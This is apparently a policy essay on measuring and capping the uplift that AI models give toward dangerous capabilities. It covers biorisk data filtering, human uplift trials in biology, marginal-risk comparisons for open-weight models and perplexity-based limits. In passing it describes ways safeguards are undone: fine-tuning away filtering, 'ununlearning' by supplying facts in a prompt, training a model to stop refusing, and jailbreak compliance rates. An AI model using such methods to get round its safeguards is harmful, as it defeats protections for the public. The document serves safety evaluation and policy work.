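To limit biological risk, the developers of Evo 2, a released open-weight model of genomes, filtered out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests whether fine-tuning Evo 2 on viral genomes can undo this filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes that this fine-tuning can improve some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities, but that nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2, which would be the reference model here, would have done.

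Developers of general language models have disclosed less. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they measured the effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future training.

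The open studies of 2026 don't settle how filtering works at the size of today's leading models. Rathi and Radford's largest model was about a quarter the size of O'Brien's, and Glarou and Jaggi's was smaller still.

### How a model can do more than its data taught it

Even a perfect filter wouldn't set a firm limit on what a model can do, because the model can infer missing facts from the data that remain. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model then stated that the city was Paris and used this to answer further questions, without writing out any reasoning. Smaller models did this less reliably. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned facts about fictional chatbots and could then infer which of them had produced sample replies, while the smaller GPT-4o mini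 showed no sign of this ability.

Solving these puzzles is much easier than reconstructing a field of science, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models reason far better. The puzzles show that two models with the same gap in their training data can differ in whether they can fill it.

Test scores can also rise without any correct hazardous facts in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues added false biology texts to the data to strengthen their filter, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on the biothreat test. They suspect that familiarity with biology helped the models exploit weaknesses in the questions.

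Search tools give a model another source of knowledge by adding outside text to its prompt. O'Brien's filtered models could use such text, but circuit breaking made them much worse at it, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. All of the defenses failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it an abstract containing the answer. A company that runs the model on its own servers can limit what the search tool returns. Rathi and Radford add that a model without built-in knowledge has to reason about the subject at length, which gives a monitoring program more to detect. Neither protection applies once people have downloaded the model.

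Users can also supply the knowledge themselves, which Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) call "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning*. Suppose a developer removes everything about tigers from a model that still knows what a cat is and that zebras are big and striped. A user can then explain that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing the concepts "big" and "striped" as well would prevent this but would damage the model's knowledge of zebras.

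Better unlearning can't solve this problem, because a model trained without any material on tigers has it too. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. The problem is especially awkward for a relative cap, because if the retrained model can give a dangerous answer after a short explanation, the capped model may give the same answer without exceeding its baseline. The safe model in near access-freeness has the same weakness.

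How much this matters depends on how much information the user has to supply. Someone who pastes in a complete laboratory procedure gains little when the model repeats it, but someone who describes the properties of an explosive and gets back a recipe gains a great deal. The main example in *UnUnlearning* is closer to the second case. O'Brien's test with abstracts is closer to the first, because each abstract contained the answer, so it doesn't measure how much filtered models can derive from a few hints.

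### Choosing the reference

A cap based on "what a model without this data would know" has to specify the reference model's size, its training and the data it lacks. It also has to specify how much text the filter removes and which tools and documents both models may use during the test.

The training method matters as well, even when the data are identical. Glarou and Jaggi filtered the data and also interrupted ordinary training every 50 steps to make some of the removed medical documents less probable. At about a billion parameters, the resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with the unfiltered one, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Later training that teaches a model to reason could instead help it infer what the filter removed, so the cap should cover that stage too.

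A regulator then has to decide whether to keep one small reference or build a new one for each generation. A small fixed reference is cheap, and the limit it sets doesn't change. O'Brien and colleagues did all their main training under a contract worth $476,000 and published the models, so anyone can run the comparison. But these models are weak by current standards. A much larger model could beat them on a virology test by reasoning from general biology, even if its developer had removed every virology paper. The cap would then stop a developer who had filtered perfectly, which makes sense if the aim is to limit what people can get from the model but not if it is to check whether the developer removed the data.

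Rebuilding the reference with each generation gives a fairer test of the data's effect, because both models have the same size, training and tools. This requires a second full training run, though a developer may be able to avoid most of it. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, and suggest that a developer could add the removed material back later fairly efficiently. The developer could save a copy of the filtered model before adding the material back and use that copy as an approximate reference.

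Rebuilding the reference model also lets the permitted level of knowledge rise. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than smaller ones, but they improved more slowly than unfiltered models, so the gap widened with size. The researchers warn that the gap could start to narrow, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter. The new reference and the new product could then both have the skill, and the product would still pass the comparison. Good filters may also become harder to build. Rathi and Radford labeled their data with models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company training the world's most capable model can't do that.

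The fixed reference is the better choice for a cap meant to limit danger, even though it will sometimes stop a carefully filtered model. A regulator that prefers to rebuild the reference should at least give each new one the same test as the first, and limit how far the references may rise.

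## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

A reference model shows what an AI system would know without certain data. Many safety rules instead concern how much more people can do with the system than without it, which uplift trials measure directly. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both groups the same task. The control group gets the baseline tools, usually an internet connection, and the other group gets those tools plus a model. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill and motivation, so if one does better by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause. For a relative cap, the control group's performance is the baseline, and the tolerance is the amount of uplift the rule allows.

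By late 2026, trials had shown that AI helps people answer hard biology questions and write better plans. The evidence that it helps people in real laboratories is weaker. The largest public laboratory trial found no significant increase in the number of novices who finished the work, but it used models from mid-2025 and was too small to rule out a doubling.

### Differences, ratios and odds ratios

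Suppose 2% of the control group and 6% of the people with the model succeed at a task. The ratio of the success rates is three, and the difference is four percentage points. If 1,000 people tried the task, the model would add 40 successes. It would also add 40 if it raised the success rate from 30% to 34%, but the ratio would then be 1.13.

A limit on harm should usually be based on the difference in success rates rather than their ratio, since the difference determines how many more people succeed. Koessler and colleagues wanted increases in risk stated in absolute terms for the same reason. A ratio may apply better to people whose chances of success are much lower than the volunteers', but confirming this would require testing such people.

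Some studies report an odds ratio, which is easy to misread as a ratio of success rates. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When a success rate rises from 20% to 60%, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, so the odds ratio is six although the success rate only tripled.

| Control group | With the model | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
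| 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3 | 3.1 | about 370 |
| 20% | 60% | 40 points | 3 | 6 | about 20 |
| 30% | 34% | 4 points | 1.13 | 1.2 | about 2,100 |

The last column gives the approximate group size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Success at dangerous tasks is rare, so studying it takes large groups.

Companies mostly do not specify the tolerance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) says that its members' biosafety rules all refer to "significant," "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and that developers have to judge for themselves what those words mean.

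### What developers and governments report now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September, reports uplift scores based on expert ratings rather than a controlled trial. Experts developed scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Each expert had to imagine the baseline, and disagreement like this is a good reason to measure the baseline instead.

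In another exercise, five biologists with PhDs worked with language-model specialists for 16 hours on a defense against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists, and the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists'. All five teams had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how well anyone would have done without it. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but none of them tried it that way. MCNAIR's review of the public evidence notes that Anthropic bases its conclusion that the model can't replace rare experts mostly on human testing of this kind.

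Anthropic had used control groups earlier in 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, it lists two uplift trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. An outside summary of the results, *Section 2*, gives average scores on the virology protocol of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for people with the most autonomous version of the model. Other summaries give different scores but also report higher scores with the model. Protocols written with Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

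The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. A fivefold increase could mean a rise from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, so we can't tell from the ratio alone how many more people would succeed. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that protocols written by models have since proved feasible in a laboratory. That is evidence about the quality of the instructions, but a novice still has to carry them out.

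In a much larger Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts plan hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a search engine, some used an unreleased Amazon model, and others planned without the model on one day and revised their plans with it on another. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

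The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the rating scale, and appeared both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. Only radiological planning met this standard. Amazon then trained the model against this misuse and updated its content filters, and the revised model passed a repeat of the test.

The design weakens the comparison in two ways. Nobody revised a plan on a second day without the model, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may come from the extra time. Gupta and colleagues also say they balanced the groups by experience with language models, but don't mention assigning people at random. Requiring both kinds of uplift guards against false alarms, but a model could then greatly help people write new plans and still pass because it didn't help them revise. In at least one of the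 four domains, the two measures moved significantly in opposite directions.

### The first planning trials

The earliest trials found little uplift. In January 2024, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The model raised the average accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant.

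That month the research organization RAND published a study in which teams planned biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Gupta and colleagues report that there were 15 teams and that the viability of their plans did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.64). The models dated from the summer of 2023, and their safeguards sometimes prevented them from helping. OpenAI had avoided this problem by giving its participants a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions.

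Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 showed a much larger effect. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans, and the people with Claude scored about 2.5 times as high as the control group. The institute lists no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, whose GPT-4 study was by then 18 months old.

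A plan can earn most of the available points and still fail because of one mistake, so a score 2.5 times as high doesn't mean that 2.5 times as many attacks would work. Anthropic reported that even the best plan in its earlier planning trials contained errors that would have made it fail.

### Biology problems on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests. Ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI on a fixed schedule, so this part wasn't randomized. The other 47 had scientific training and could program. Most of them did one long coding task under a randomly assigned condition.

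The headline figure, that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4, which is still a large effect. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper explaining the method. They suggest that this removed most of AI's advantage, because participants no longer had to find the right source. If they are right, measured uplift depends heavily on how good the control group's documents are. This result is less reliable than the others, however, because they accidentally left out part of the instructions.

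The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. Some novices evidently overruled or misused correct answers, so a trial can understate what a person could achieve by trusting the model.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carries over to physical work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks based on how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus, and participants could try each one as often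 as they liked. The staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, so they had to work out which materials they needed.

The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

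AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the control group. In an analysis they hadn't planned, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

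As the weeks went by, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

### Why plans and laboratory work give different answers

Active Site ran the laboratory trial, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, compares biology tests to a driver's manual, which people can memorize without being able to drive. A video may teach cell handling better than a written description. Novices also can't easily tell when a model is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

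Scoring also affects what a trial can detect. A grader can give a plan credit for each good part, but in a laboratory one failed step can stop everything after it. Suppose 55% of people can do the first of three tasks, 20% the second and 50% the third. If the tasks are independent, 5.5% complete all three. A model that raises success at the first task to 69% but doesn't help with the others raises overall completion to only 6.9%, a gain far too small for a trial of 153 people to detect.

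Laboratory trials may be inaccurate, so these reasons don't show that planning trials exaggerate the effect of AI. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, points out that a trial's result depends on the users' skill as well as the model, and many users are slow to learn what a model can do. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, though Hong and colleagues found no sign that those who uploaded more did better. The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attack, because an attacker would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory. Nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in practice.

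### What a small trial can rule out

Hong and colleagues designed their trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A rough calculation from their counts puts the effect of AI between a loss of 10 percentage points and a gain of 7. This rules out the 22-point gain they had assumed, but not a rise from 6.6% to 13%.

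The rules for a cap must settle whether this uncertainty counts for or against the developer. If a model passes whenever a trial finds no significant difference, a developer can improve its chances by testing fewer people. The p-value in the TOFU unlearning benchmark had the same flaw. A better rule would require the whole plausible range for AI's effect to lie below a set tolerance, such as five percentage points. This trial would fail under that rule, even though slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it. If AI made no difference and 6% of people finished either way, a developer would need about 350 people per group for an 80% chance of passing with a five-point tolerance.

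A trial with ten people in each group can reveal only very large effects. If nobody in the control group succeeds and eight of ten people with AI do, chance is an unlikely explanation. But if nobody succeeds in either group, the model may still be dangerous, because even when one person in four can do a task, all ten people in a group will fail about 6% of the time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot, points out that small studies aren't sufficient just because no study size is objectively best.

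Counting answers instead of people can hide how few people a trial tested. Zhang's ten non-scientists each answered many questions, which gives a good estimate of how much AI helped those ten, but a less reliable estimate of how much it would help other non-scientists.

### Keeping AI out of the control group

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests, warns that a control group with internet access may no longer be free of AI. Search engines display AI answers and link to some pages written by language models. Participants can also ask a chatbot for help after they go home.

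Hong and colleagues blocked known AI tools, including AI answers in search results, on the participants' devices and on the network. They also banned homework and messaging, and let people read online forums but not post to them. In a survey at the end, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted using AI occasionally, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. They told the control group to use a search tab without AI answers and logged model use on their own platform, but they couldn't see what people did elsewhere. They argue that most people on the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were hourly staff with no bonus for good results.

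The effect of cheating is easy to estimate. If a share $c$ of the control group secretly uses the model and benefits as much as the treatment group, then

$$\text{measured difference}=(1-c)\times\text{true difference}.$$

Suppose 10% of participants succeed without AI and 40% succeed with it. If a fifth of the control group cheats by using AI, the group's success rate rises to 16%. The measured difference between the groups falls from 30 points to 24, and the ratio of their success rates falls from 4 to 2.5. This makes the model seem safer than it is, so a developer that wants to pass a cap has little reason to stop cheating in its own control group. The four people in Hong's trial could have hidden at most about a twentieth of the true difference.

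Researchers may also give the control group AI on purpose. If most people already have last year's model, for example, researchers may want to measure what the new one adds. Suppose 10% of people succeed with the internet alone, 30% with last year's model and 40% with the new one. The new model's uplift is 30 percentage points over the internet but only 10 over last year's model. Both figures are correct, but someone who saw only the smaller one wouldn't know that four times as many people succeed with the new model as with the internet alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticizes many capability thresholds for not specifying whether people in the baseline have AI.

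One solution is to give one group only the internet, a second group an older model and a third the new model. The Mythos Preview virology trial included all three groups. Another solution is to limit the control group to tools from an earlier year, which the Frontier Model Forum says can prevent a "shifting goalpost" but may become too inflexible as the world changes. This is also hard to do, because researchers can block chatbots but can't easily recreate the web of 2023. Whichever design they use, researchers should publish each group's success rate, so that readers can see participants' ability rising even when the measured uplift stays the same.

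Old results can also serve as a baseline. METR values the laboratory trial partly because it showed how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. Future researchers could compare a new AI group with Hong's 6.6%, provided they used the same tasks and rules. But people would not be randomly assigned to the two groups, so the new volunteers might be more skilled than those of 2025.

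The group with AI needs a clear definition too. Hong and colleagues gave their participants new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended. This is realistic, but the result describes a changing set of models and can't show whether any one of them meets a cap. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the model version fixed. The trial also has to specify the safeguards. For an open-weight model, it should test a version without safeguards, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them. Safeguards may not change the result much for other models either. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

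### Standards for human baselines

When researchers say that AI lets novices outperform experts, they are also using the experts as a baseline. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four tests, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI or ask colleagues. They might have scored higher with more time, and might have stayed ahead of the novices if they had used AI too.

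*Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 studies that compare AI with people. It concludes that researchers don't measure or document human performance well enough to support reliable comparisons, including claims that a model is "super-human." Its checklist covers how to design, carry out and report a human baseline. Researchers running a trial for a cap on uplift should at least report who took part, which tools and how much time participants had, and how they checked that participants followed the rules.

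*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines for such trials. One requires new causal claims to have a p-value below 0.005, a tenth of the usual cutoff. This helps scientists avoid announcing effects that aren't real, but it could do harm in a safety rule, because a model passes more easily when uplift is harder to establish. A regulator could keep the strict standard but apply it to the developer's claim that uplift is below the tolerance.

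Good trials also take longer than companies usually wait before a release. METR reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for more than a year. Companies released four new frontier models while it ran. Since few developers would hold back every model for that long, METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. If a trial later shows too much uplift, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model it still controls. An open-weight model would need its trial before release, because the developer can't recall the copies.

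## Comparisons between whole models

Trials with people are too slow and expensive for most releases, so developers usually compare a new model's test scores with those of other models. They can then argue for release on the grounds that the new model adds little to what people can already use.

### The marginal-risk framework

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out what such an argument has to contain. They ask how much an open-weight model adds to the risk of misuse, compared with closed models, which people can reach only through a company's servers, and with older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps:

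1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Assess the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Assess the defenses that already exist.
4. Collect evidence of the marginal risk, which is what open models add despite those defenses.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Suppose the threat is a fraudster who uses a model to write emails that trick office workers into giving up their passwords. Fraudsters already write such emails by hand or with closed chatbots. Spam filters stop many of them, and requiring a phone code at login makes a stolen password less useful. To measure marginal risk, an analyst would compare how many accounts fraudsters break into with and without the open model. Showing that the model can write a convincing email isn't enough, because it ignores the filters and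 the fraud that would happen anyway. The analyst would then ask whether the filters could learn to catch the new emails, and would state any assumptions, such as that fraudsters have limited time to write.

Kapoor and colleagues checked existing studies of seven kinds of misuse against these steps and concluded that the research was not enough to establish the marginal risk of open models. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders can use the same tools. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, and found good defenses hard to identify. Both judgments date from early 2024, and models have since become much better at cybersecurity.

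The framework offers a way to estimate a difference in risk, but it doesn't specify how much added risk is too much. It also has no rule for updating the baseline. An open model that adds considerable risk when it is released is part of the existing technology by the time the next developer makes an assessment.

### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI used comparisons of this kind to decide whether to release gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and train it further, so testing the models unmodified would have shown little. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated a skilled and well-funded attacker. They trained the larger model to stop refusing requests, then used reinforcement learning to make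 it as capable as they could in two dangerous fields.

For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with access to web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the result with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and with open-weight models from other developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

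Even after this training, gpt-oss scored below o3 overall. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High" capability in both fields, the level at which its rules call for stronger safeguards. Wallace and colleagues found that, compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but didn't substantially advance the frontier. On most of the biology tests, existing open models nearly matched it without any special training. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

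By comparing gpt-oss with o3, the study also indirectly compared it with a fixed, pre-AI baseline, because OpenAI defines "High" in biology by how much a model helps novices beyond the tools of 2021. If o3 falls short of "High" and gpt-oss is weaker than o3, gpt-oss falls short too. This reasoning assumes that OpenAI judged o3 correctly and that the tests cover the skills that matter. The comparison with other open-weight models used a post-AI baseline, which rises whenever someone releases a stronger open-weight model.

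Wallace and colleagues compared a specially trained gpt-oss with rivals that had no such training, a cautious choice because it exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds. But the results describe what one team could achieve in 2025, and attackers can later combine the same downloaded model with better training methods and tools. Being no more capable than o3 also doesn't make gpt-oss equally safe, because OpenAI can monitor how people use o3 and cut off their access. A result that holds on "most" tests leaves unclear whether a cap applies to each test or to the average. A model could be well ahead on the one skill that an attacker lacks and still have an ordinary average score.

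In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2025) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When evaluators used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This result compares safeguards rather than knowledge, and it matters most for models that people use through a company's service.

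### Perplexity and its logarithm

In late 2026, the leading American companies began to discuss limits on general capability instead of particular dangers. OpenAI proposed to measure it with perplexity, the score for how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". At each word, one looks up the probability that the model gave to the word that actually comes next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results. With some invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

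| Next word | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| like | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| chocolate | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Average | | 1.07 |

The average, 1.07, is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. The perplexity is $e^{1.07}\approx2.9$, so the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among three equally likely words. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.2 would have a loss of 0.84. Because the loss is an average over every token in a test text, a small decrease represents a large improvement. Lowering it by 0.15 makes the correct 1,000-token continuation about $10^{65}$ times as probable.

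Developers measure this loss at the end of pretraining, the long stage of learning to predict text that comes before reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what AI can do comes from pretraining, and that other methods mainly harness it. He published the essay on November 22 along with the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which competitors can use to see where OpenAI stands. OpenAI measures these losses on a fixed sample of its internal code that it keeps out of the training data. In *OpenAI 公开大模型 "困惑度" 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, 杨 (2026) lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level of loss.

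| Loss on OpenAI's code | Abilities |
|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | Solving long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 (expected) | New abilities that nobody yet knows how to test for |

The last row is a major reason to use the measure. A test for virology knowledge can't detect an ability that its designers never thought of. A falling loss can at least show that a model is moving beyond earlier models, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

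Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Developers would promise not to go past a limit until they understood their models' behavior better and could monitor it better, for example with a successor to today's programs that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be.

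This is an absolute threshold on a shared scale, since it names no comparison system. The limit would move only when developers reached a safety milestone, so a competitor's release couldn't loosen it. Setting the limit soon would matter, though. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. Getting from there to 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the newer rate, compared with almost a year and a half at the older one.

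Nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable. On OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss were 0.60, but only 13% if it were 0.30. According to 杨, Pachocki admits that this minimum is unknown and that small drops close to it could bring large gains in intelligence.

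### Why the companies' scales do not match

Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes shared measures and gives Anthropic's own losses in return, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. A more basic problem is that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. As a result, only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

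Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss scales differ greatly. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives losses of 0.313 for Claude 1, from March 2023, and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. If the scales were the same, Claude 1 would be far ahead of OpenAI's strongest unreleased model, which has a loss of 0.732.

Part of such a gap can come from how each model's text is split into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage of code equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o,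 so even one company's figures may not be fully consistent.

The choice of text is harder to fix. One company's code may simply be more repetitive than another's. To compare all models on one scale, the companies would need a common text that none of their models had seen in training.

Until they have one, each company could compare its new models with its own earlier ones, which would be a relative cap with the company's previous model as the baseline. thezvi also thinks comparisons within a family of models matter most at first. But a fair tolerance would be hard to set. A drop of 0.03 is 4% of the loss of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) and 13% of Fable 5.2's, and nobody can tell which company would get the larger allowance without knowing the floor for each text.

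### Equal loss and unequal ability

Even on a single scale, models with the same loss can differ widely in ability. Anthropic combines many tests into one score with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure from the research group Epoch AI. Faisal and 机器之心 give these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
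| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used much more reinforcement learning to make o1 and o3, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This raised their scores 15 to 22 points above GPT-4o's but left the loss almost unchanged. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan therefore treats a low loss as a sign that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a high loss doesn't show that a model is weak.

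Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had losses of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Among the newer models in 机器之心's figures, an unreleased model from August 2026 has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

Loss still has some use despite these examples. Anthropic's best unreleased model has both the lowest loss in the company's data, at 0.225, and the highest score, at 186.3. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue if a cap held loss constant, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's pretrained version on web pages, code and other text that appeared after the models were trained, and corrected for differences in tokens.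 At any given loss, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%) didn't require a lower loss.

If the same were true of the leading companies, freezing the loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it is, and the OpenAI figures are a reason to expect a weaker effect. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points in about a year at almost constant loss, three times the rate Ivanov found. All of Ivanov's models came out after o1 introduced this kind of training, so the estimate doesn't include the arrival of a new training method. Companies under a cap would also put more effort into finding a new method.

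The philosopher Toby Ord criticized OpenAI's curve, arguing that recent models train on more code, which could lower their loss on code without making them more capable in general. Ivanov's results answer this criticism, because the estimate stayed much the same whether the test text was code or ordinary web pages.

### What a limit on loss would encourage

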